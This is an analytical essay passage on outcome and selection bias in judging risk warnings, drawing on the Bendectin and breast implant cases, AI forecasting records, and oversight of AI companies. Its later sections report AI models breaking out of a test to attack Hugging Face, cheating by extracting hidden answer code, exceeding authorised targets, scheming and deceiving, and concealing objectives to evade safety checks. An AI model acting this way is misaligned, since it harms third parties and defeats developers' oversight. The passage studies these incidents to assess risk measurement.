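Readers may judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they agree on how likely a disaster was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition caused chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Twenty students rated that decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 in the version where the operation succeeded and −0.05 in the version where the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both.

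Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said it should not, but they showed the bias too. A later experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so hidden skill or knowledge could not affect who won. In one, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The first experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people.

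Suppose the manager who received the memo decided to wait three months for more data. Hindsight bias makes the danger seem more obvious than it was. Outcome bias makes the decision to wait seem worse, even to a reader who accepts that the chance of harm was only 25%. Waiting may still have been wrong, because a 25% chance of killing patients can justify stopping a trial whether or not the drug later proves safe.

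Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision for an outsider who does not know what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. A disaster at a secretive company is therefore some evidence that its managers had reason to worry. Once lawyers have obtained the company's files, readers can judge the managers by what they knew, and the outcome should count for less. A practical safeguard would be to show the files to experts who do not know how the case ended.

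### Selection on the outcome

Even an unbiased reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of disasters. Political scientists made a similar mistake about economic growth. To explain why some developing countries grew so fast, many studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

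Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, scored labour repression in a much wider range of developing countries and compared it with growth from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% in the wider sample, where countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. Governments in slow-growing countries repressed workers just as often as those in fast-growing ones. Geddes cautions that such a simple comparison cannot disprove the theory that repression helps growth, but the five success stories gave no good reason to believe it.

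The same problem arises with warnings inside companies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects are dangerous, and someone inside warns about 80% of the dangerous projects and 30% of the safe ones. Half of the dangerous projects end in disaster, whether or not anyone warned about them.

| Type of project | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, ended in disaster | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Dangerous, no disaster | 40 | 10 | 50 |
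| Safe | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Managers received warnings about 350 projects, and only 40 of these (11%) ended in disaster. The warnings were still useful, because disaster struck only 1.5% of the projects without one. An investigator who studies only the 50 disasters will find a warning in 40 of them (80%) and may conclude too readily that managers ignored clear signs of danger. Calculating the 11% and the 1.5% also requires data on the projects that did not end in disaster.

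A collection of disasters also leaves out managers who listened to warnings and prevented a disaster. If managers had acted on half of the warnings about dangerous projects and removed the danger, 20 warned projects and 10 others would have ended in disaster. The investigator would still find a warning in two-thirds of the disasters, but would not see the 40 projects that someone had made safe.

Relying on court records, such as the Vioxx documents, adds further selection bias, because a company whose scientists had similar worries about a drug that proved safe would rarely have to open its files. Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias matters even to researchers who don't want to generalise beyond their own cases. A single case can show how a company concealed a risk, for example by choosing which deaths to count. But to explain why that company concealed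 it, researchers need to compare it with companies that behaved differently.

Companies that were accused even though their reassurances largely held up are especially useful for comparison. Lawsuits opened many of their files too, so outsiders can examine them in the same way.

### Bendectin

Bendectin was a tablet for nausea in pregnancy. According to the FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999), the agency approved it in 1956 with three ingredients: the antihistamine doxylamine, vitamin B6, and dicyclomine, which relaxes muscle spasms. The maker removed dicyclomine in 1976 after the FDA concluded that it did not make the tablets more effective. *Individual Characteristics of Mass Torts Case Congregations*, by Spiro, Witcher and colleagues, estimates that more than 10 million women took Bendectin and about 2,100 people claimed it had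 caused harm.

The public had some reason for suspicion. US Thalidomide's *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* recounts that Bendectin's maker, Richardson-Merrell, had earlier given American doctors samples of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. In October 1979, a prominent lawyer handling Bendectin cases prompted the *National Enquirer* to publish a story linking the drug to birth defects.

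About 3% of babies have a major birth defect whatever their mothers take. If 10 million pregnant women took a harmless drug, about 300,000 would still have a baby with a defect. Researchers therefore compared women who took Bendectin with women who did not. By 1993, more than 30 published studies had covered over 130,000 patients, and none had found that it caused birth defects. In 1994, McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues pooled the evidence and estimated the risk of a malformation at 0.95 times the normal rate, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 1.04. Lamm had been an expert witness for the company, but other researchers could check the result against the published studies.

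The company, by then called Merrell Dow, stopped selling Bendectin in June 1983. It cited bad publicity and the burden of lawsuits but maintained that the evidence did not show the drug caused birth defects. In 1984, it offered $120 million to settle all current and future claims, according to S.D. Ohio's *In Re Richardson-Merrell, Inc* (1985). An appeals court blocked the arrangement because the trial judge lacked the power to approve it. A single trial on whether Bendectin caused birth defects then covered more than 800 cases, and the jury sided with the company.

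Some juries found against Merrell Dow, the maker of Bendectin. The Pink Sheet's *Bendectin $95 Mil. Judgment Against Merrell Dow in D.C. Federal Court* reported a large award to one family in 1987, when the company said it had won 13 of 17 trials. Judges overturned the juries' awards to plaintiffs, and according to Sanders, in *Bendectin on Trial*, nobody had collected any damages after twenty years.

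The plaintiffs' experts also had a stake, since the lawyers who paid them needed a particular conclusion. One of them, Alan Done, argued that studies which showed little individually could fit together like a mosaic. Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), by a lawyer openly hostile to the plaintiffs' case, quotes a court's description of this argument. Combining weak studies is legitimate, and McKeigue and colleagues did it too. But if the studies' results scatter evenly around no effect, combining them strengthens the case that there is no effect.

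An expert can also have a reputation at stake. William McBride, an Australian doctor who was among the first to warn about thalidomide, testified against Bendectin. A tribunal later found that he had falsified data in animal experiments on a drug with similar effects, and he lost his licence in 1993. His correct warning about thalidomide had made him famous, which may have given him a reason to look for another drug like it.

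The best-known Bendectin case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, reached the Supreme Court in 1993. The plaintiffs relied on animal studies, comparisons of chemical structure and new analyses of old data. Lower courts had rejected this evidence partly because it was unpublished and produced only for the lawsuits, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Daubert Standard*. The Supreme Court told judges to assess whether an expert's methods were reliable, not just whether other scientists generally accepted them. The Los Angeles Times' *Makers of Drug Bendectin Win Appeals Round* (1995) reports that an appeals court then excluded the plaintiffs' studies and dismissed the case.

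Bendectin's withdrawal may have harmed some women. *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination* reports that hospital admissions for the most severe form of pregnancy sickness doubled afterwards, though the timing alone does not prove that the withdrawal caused the increase. In 1999, the FDA concluded that the company had not withdrawn Bendectin for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and in 2013 it approved the same combination under another name.

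Some questions about the drug's safety remain open. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy* concludes that the combination is safe for the fetus overall but cites a large Quebec study that found more malformations. *In utero exposure to antiemetic and risk of adult-onset colorectal cancer* found three times the rate of bowel cancer among adults whose mothers had taken the original three-ingredient tablets. Dicyclomine, one of the three ingredients, may be responsible, or women who took the tablets may have differed in other ways. Neither finding supports the verdicts of the 1980s, but Merrell Dow's reassurance covered fewer risks than the word "safe" might suggest.

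### Silicone breast implants

Surgeons began using silicone gel breast implants in the early 1960s, before American law required manufacturers to show that medical devices were safe. By the 1980s, some women with implants had developed connective tissue diseases, such as lupus and scleroderma, in which the immune system attacks the body. They blamed silicone that had leaked from the implants. In December 1991, a San Francisco jury awarded one woman $7.3 million against Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer. A few months later, the FDA restricted the implants because the companies had not shown them to be safe.

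The lawsuits moved faster than the research. In 1994, manufacturers agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion, but the settlement collapsed because so many women made claims, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Spiro and colleagues estimate that 440,000 of about 2 million women with implants made claims. Most had never filed a lawsuit and were responding to notices about a settlement or bankruptcy, so the number of claims is poor evidence of how many women were ill because of their implants.

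The first large comparison appeared in June 1994. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic followed 749 women with implants and 1,498 without. Five women with implants and ten without developed a connective tissue disease, a rate of 0.67% in each group. But with so few cases, the study could not rule out a nearly threefold increase. A study of American nurses in 1995 also found no increase. In 1996, a survey of almost 400,000 women working in health care found a 24% increase, but it relied on women's own reports of illness at a time of heavy publicity.

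A federal judge appointed four independent scientists to review the evidence, and in 1998 they found no convincing link to these diseases. In 1999, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reached the same conclusion after a much wider review. It also found that implants often ruptured or caused painful hardening of the breast, and that many women needed further operations. The FDA allowed silicone implants back on general sale in 2006. Five years later, it reported a possible link to a rare lymphoma, which researchers have since tied mainly to implants with a textured surface.

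Dow Corning's files looked as bad as those of companies whose products did cause the diseases they were blamed for. In the 1970s, one of its marketing staff wrote a memo about assuring plastic surgeons, with fingers crossed, that the company was studying whether its silicone gel could leak. Jurors could reasonably infer from the memo that the company had misled surgeons about its research, but it was not evidence that silicone caused lupus, because its writer did not claim to know whether it did.

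### What settled the two disputes

Independent data settled the main question in both disputes. Merrell Dow's own judgment about birth defects was right, but it would have had the same reason to offer reassurance if Bendectin had been harmful. It also kept some evidence to itself. *8-Way Randomized Controlled Trial of Doxylamine, Pyridoxine and Dicyclomine* (Zhang and Persaud, 2017) reported a previously unpublished trial of 2,308 women from the 1970s, which tested whether the drug relieved nausea, not whether it was safe for the fetus. Dow Corning's case is weaker evidence of good judgment. The company was partly lucky, because it had sold implants for about 30 years without the long-term studies needed to know whether they caused these diseases.

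Outsiders could check both products without the companies' help. Birth defects appear within months, and doctors and hospitals keep their own records of them. Connective tissue diseases develop more slowly, but researchers could find thousands of women with implants and compare them with those without.

These two disputes can't show how often accused companies are right. Both became famous partly because the accusations failed, so they too are selected by outcome. They do show that alarming memos, large verdicts and thousands of claims can accumulate around a product that did not cause the disease blamed on it.

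### What a better test would need

A fair comparison would start before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could list 1,000 new products as they went on sale and record which of the five conditions applied to each. They would ask the companies' experts for the probability of specific events, such as a regulator withdrawing the product within ten years, and keep the answers sealed. They could later compare those answers with public statements to detect concealment, and with what happened to measure error.

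Such a study would be slow, and experts who knew about it might answer more carefully than usual. If only 1% of the products failed, researchers would have just ten failures to learn from. They would learn more by also asking about common events, such as recalls, new safety warnings or the results of follow-up trials.

Even with a perfect sample, the conditions would be hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, anyone with a gauge can check their forecasts, and much of the data is public. Lead and asbestos harmed people slowly, which left the companies in control of most of the evidence and made independent checks difficult. If experts are accurate when they have fast feedback, public data and independent checks, and inaccurate when they have none of these, any one of the three could explain the difference. Five conditions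 that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, far more than the number of well-documented historical cases.

Experiments and changes in the law can separate them by altering one condition while the rest stay the same. The Gujarat experiment came closer to this than any historical case by assigning plants at random, although it changed several features of the audits at once. Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can compare places that change a rule with places that don't. Suppose one state starts requiring independent checks, and its companies go from understating a risk by 10 percentage points to understating it by 4. In a neighbouring state with no new rule, the understatement falls from 9 points to 8. The estimated effect of the checks is the difference between the two improvements:

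(10 − 4) − (9 − 8) = 5 percentage points

The estimate is sound only if the two states would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the first state adopted the rule because of a scandal, its companies might have become more honest anyway.

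## What feedback AI experts get, and how their forecasts have done

Researchers have been collecting forecasts about AI since 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. Many of the outcomes are now known. These results provide a lot of evidence about how well experts predict what AI systems will be able to do, but much less about how well they judge the dangers.

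### How soon AI experts learn they were wrong

People who forecast the abilities of AI systems often learn within months whether they were right. Their environment is also fairly regular, because scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, tend to follow measurable trends. This lets forecasters find and correct their errors. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and found that the early ones underestimated the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

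Misuse and accidents leave a partial record. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure, so anyone who forecasts next year's total will soon know the result. But the total includes only reported losses, and it does not show how much of the crime depended on AI. Criminals also change their methods when defenders recognize them, which makes past patterns less reliable for forecasting.

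Some forecasts about misuse are judged by a company's assessment of its own products. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did so, but its decision is weaker feedback than a count of actual attacks would be.

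Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of control over AI, before the event. Experts on these risks lack the repeated outcomes that Kahneman and Klein thought skilled intuition requires, and nobody knows which signs reliably come before such a catastrophe. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people in two ways for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when it asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds of 1 in some number and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

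Feedback about AI's abilities can still affect a forecast of catastrophe indirectly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 was rapid, and 2% if it was slow. Leaving out anything in between, an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance should put the overall risk at

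0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If impressive new systems raise the chance of rapid progress to 75%, the overall risk becomes 8%. But those systems do not show whether the risk would be 10% if progress were rapid.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, the institute could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

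| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The same general improvement in AI systems lay behind all four results, so they are not independent and are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

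The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the specialists were further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect new technologies to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

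Across all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend.

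Participants' accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks, which is the tournament's most important result for judging AI risk. In a separate project by the institute, specialists concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The tournament suggests that past accuracy, which helps outsiders judge weather forecasters and insurers, gives them little help in deciding which group to believe about long-run risks.

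Short-run skill may still matter despite this result. Luck has a large effect on a score based on 38 questions, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Suppose the true correlation between skill and belief was 0.2, but only 30% of the variation in scores reflected skill. Researchers would then expect to see a correlation of 0.2 × √0.3, or about 0.11. With 169 people, a correlation would have to be about 0.15 to be statistically significant.

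The 2025 survey gives some further evidence, but it concerns views on when advanced AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. Epoch AI reports that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected this later. Their recent scores would therefore be little help in settling a debate between the two groups.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

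In 2025, the institute began surveying a panel of more than 300 experts every month, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In spring 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AI able to outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation would exist before 2100, and expected it in about 2050 if it came. The two forecasts use different definitions, but they are more than 20 years apart.

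The institute initially misdescribed one result from the panel, reporting that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and completes years of research in days. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that the question had asked what share of panel members would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. That share is different from the scenario's probability, just as expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the scenario.

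Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario, the least ambitious option, included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance software jobs, so respondents who expected less progress had no better option. A member of the research team replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and agreed that the report should make this clear.

The panel has since raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts from summer 2025 and spring 2026 of how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 means a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated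 AI more in the tournament, raised their average about twice as much.

Even the revised forecasts soon looked too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. When the spring survey began, the best system could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

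The median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Results since then suggest it will happen much sooner. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, the best models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The working-week figure comes from an expanded set of tasks and may not refer to 80% success. But if the 80% measure grew at the same rate from May, it would have passed eight hours in about five months. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track.

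This feedback is becoming harder to interpret as the systems improve. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says in its title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

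The panel also underestimated AI's programming skill. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached the 2030 forecast soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, however, so one lucky answer would change the score by almost 7 points.

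### The forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous math problems that each carry a large prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports the survey, put the experts' estimates at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems on the list. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another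 problem on the list, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and the panel's estimate was partly about the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many of the more doubtful forecasters thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Others doubted that AI could do the mathematics at all, because doing so would need deep new concepts, and the proofs count strongly against that view. AI researchers in general were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, cited by Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

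In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who had a clear stake as the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Panel members with high forecasts often cited his statement, while those with low forecasts ignored it or dismissed such corporate claims. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, which runs the prize, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis's prediction was much closer, although it was a rival company that released its solution, about two months after his deadline.

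### Whether insiders forecast better

Hassabis was nearly right, possibly because he could see unpublished research. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering picture. By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, the one about olympiad gold. The ledger marked these as misses:

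- Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021

Both assessments can be right. The ledger counts a late result as a miss, and by design it covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Todd's method penalizes delay less. He also has a stake in the comparison, since he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

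Former insiders also expected slightly too much. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the two later raised to about 75%. At that rate, a change the scenario placed a year ahead would take 16 months. They graded their own work, but outsiders can check many of the figures. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

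Less prominent insiders don't seem to hold unusual views. In the panel's first surveys, people in the AI industry made forecasts much like those of economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the panel's industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, too few to show whether staff there know something others don't.

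Knowledge is also hard to distinguish from optimism, because someone who always predicts fast progress will look well informed when progress is fast. Forecasts of things that went slowly would be a better test. In the 2025 survey, respondents, most of them close to the field, forecast several benchmark scores accurately but expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. They also expected three leading AI companies to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, about half the true figure, so they did not simply exaggerate AI's importance.

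Insiders' skill may not extend to the events that decide how dangerous AI becomes. A forecast of catastrophe depends on how governments and companies react to a dangerous system as well as on what the system can do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI's abilities have done worse on politics, economics and culture, and that these will increasingly shape what happens. The annual State of AI Report's own forecasts show a similar pattern. With half credit for partial successes, they scored 75% on what the industry would do but 38% on geopolitics. This is weak support, because only four of the forecasts compared were about geopolitics.

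### Safety tests as near misses

Experts can get some feedback on loss of control from cases where an AI system deceives people, sabotages work or exceeds its permissions without causing a catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate damage was limited and that many people called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models using misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks.

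OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Such a test gives developers useful feedback because they can repeat it on every new model and see whether a change in training has reduced the behaviour, much as air traffic controllers do with close encounters.

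A model that passes every trial in a test may still pose a serious risk. If it completes 1,000 trials without a breach, its true breach rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule, or 3,000 breaches in a million similar tasks. Real tasks also differ from the test. Training a model to avoid repeating the last incident may not prevent a different one.

Deception makes incidents even harder to count. A model that cheats skilfully may leave no sign, whereas aircraft that nearly collide still show up on radar. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and noted that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats. If a later model has a lower detected rate, it may be more honest, have received different instructions, or be better at avoiding detection.

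Tests measure how often a model misbehaves but not how often misbehaviour leads to catastrophe. Suppose a company finds that its models try to escape their controls once in every 10,000 tasks. The risk of catastrophe per task is 1 in 10 billion if one attempt in a million would cause one, but 1 in 10 million if one attempt in 1,000 would. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate that share. It could also rise as models become more capable, so an estimate for today's systems might not apply to the next ones.

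Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the incident that they feared the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. By the employees' account, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time, and added no new security measures. The warning looks accurate in hindsight, but to judge how well OpenAI's staff foresee such failures, outsiders would need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by a failure.

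## Who can check AI companies' risk judgments, and what the experts stand to gain

Only OpenAI could compile a full list of its staff's warnings, including warnings of harms that did not happen. Likewise, only AI companies could compile most of the evidence about the dangers of their new systems. Outsiders depend on what the companies publish, on evaluators the companies let in, and on employees who may lose their jobs for talking. Nearly everyone with an informed opinion also has something to gain or lose by it.

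### What the companies know and what they publish

AI companies usually work with a model for some time before releasing it. Their staff can read its written reasoning, inspect its training records and watch how it behaves on real work. Outsiders learn what they found mainly from system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. These describe a model's abilities, its safety test results and the safeguards the company added.

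Some system cards contain unwelcome findings. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic wrote that it had since largely fixed the problem. But companies decide which tests to run and which results to publish. They also usually publish a card only when they release the model, and by then their own staff may have been using it for months.

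This internal use is becoming a larger part of the risk. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public, that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It said a misaligned model could therefore undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. It also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline.

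If so, seeing the internal data would help outsiders less than it did in the Vioxx case. Merck's statistician had counted the deaths, and anyone who read the memorandum could see the excess deaths. An AI company may hold all the data on a model and still not know whether the model is dangerous, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

The clearest complaint about withheld findings concerns OpenAI's research on jobs. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing its economics team's unfavourable results, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One of them, data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm. The team did publish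 a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

These complaints come from people who quit, and they do not show that OpenAI suppressed any particular result. But if a company publishes good news more readily than bad, the public record can mislead, as it did under the asbestos companies' contract with the Saranac Laboratory.

### Who lets the evaluators in

METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute are among the best-known outside evaluators. They run their own tests instead of relying on a company's summary, much as Gujarat's engineering colleges took their own samples of air and water. Unlike the colleges, which could turn up unannounced, an evaluator needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

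AI companies' control over access to their models is a more serious problem than payment. British taxpayers fund the institute, and METR, a non-profit, says it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. But the institute began without legal power to demand a model, and it tests unreleased ones by agreement with their developers. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR added that its other published reports had not needed such approval. Even if OpenAI changed nothing, evaluators who hope to test a company's next model have a reason to avoid disputes with it.

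After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI has also promised to allow outside safety monitors into the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but will take other steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. Evaluators inside a company could observe models that it uses but has not released, but they would be independent only if the company could not remove them for an unwelcome report.

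Current laws give outside evaluators uneven support. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any.

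The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. The company does not choose or pay these experts and cannot dismiss them, so this meets the definition of independent verification. But the power is only a few months old and will improve companies' judgment only if the Commission uses it.

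### No licence to lose

AI researchers have no licence to lose by understating a danger, and no licensing board to back them if they disclose one.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details.

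Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

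Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. AI companies have legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that criminals could exploit, so an employee with good motives can still do harm by sharing too much. But whichever account is true, the dismissals may lead other researchers to share less with evaluators if they do not know which messages could get them fired. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

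Whistleblower law might not have helped them. California's act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not reports to an outside evaluator such as METR.

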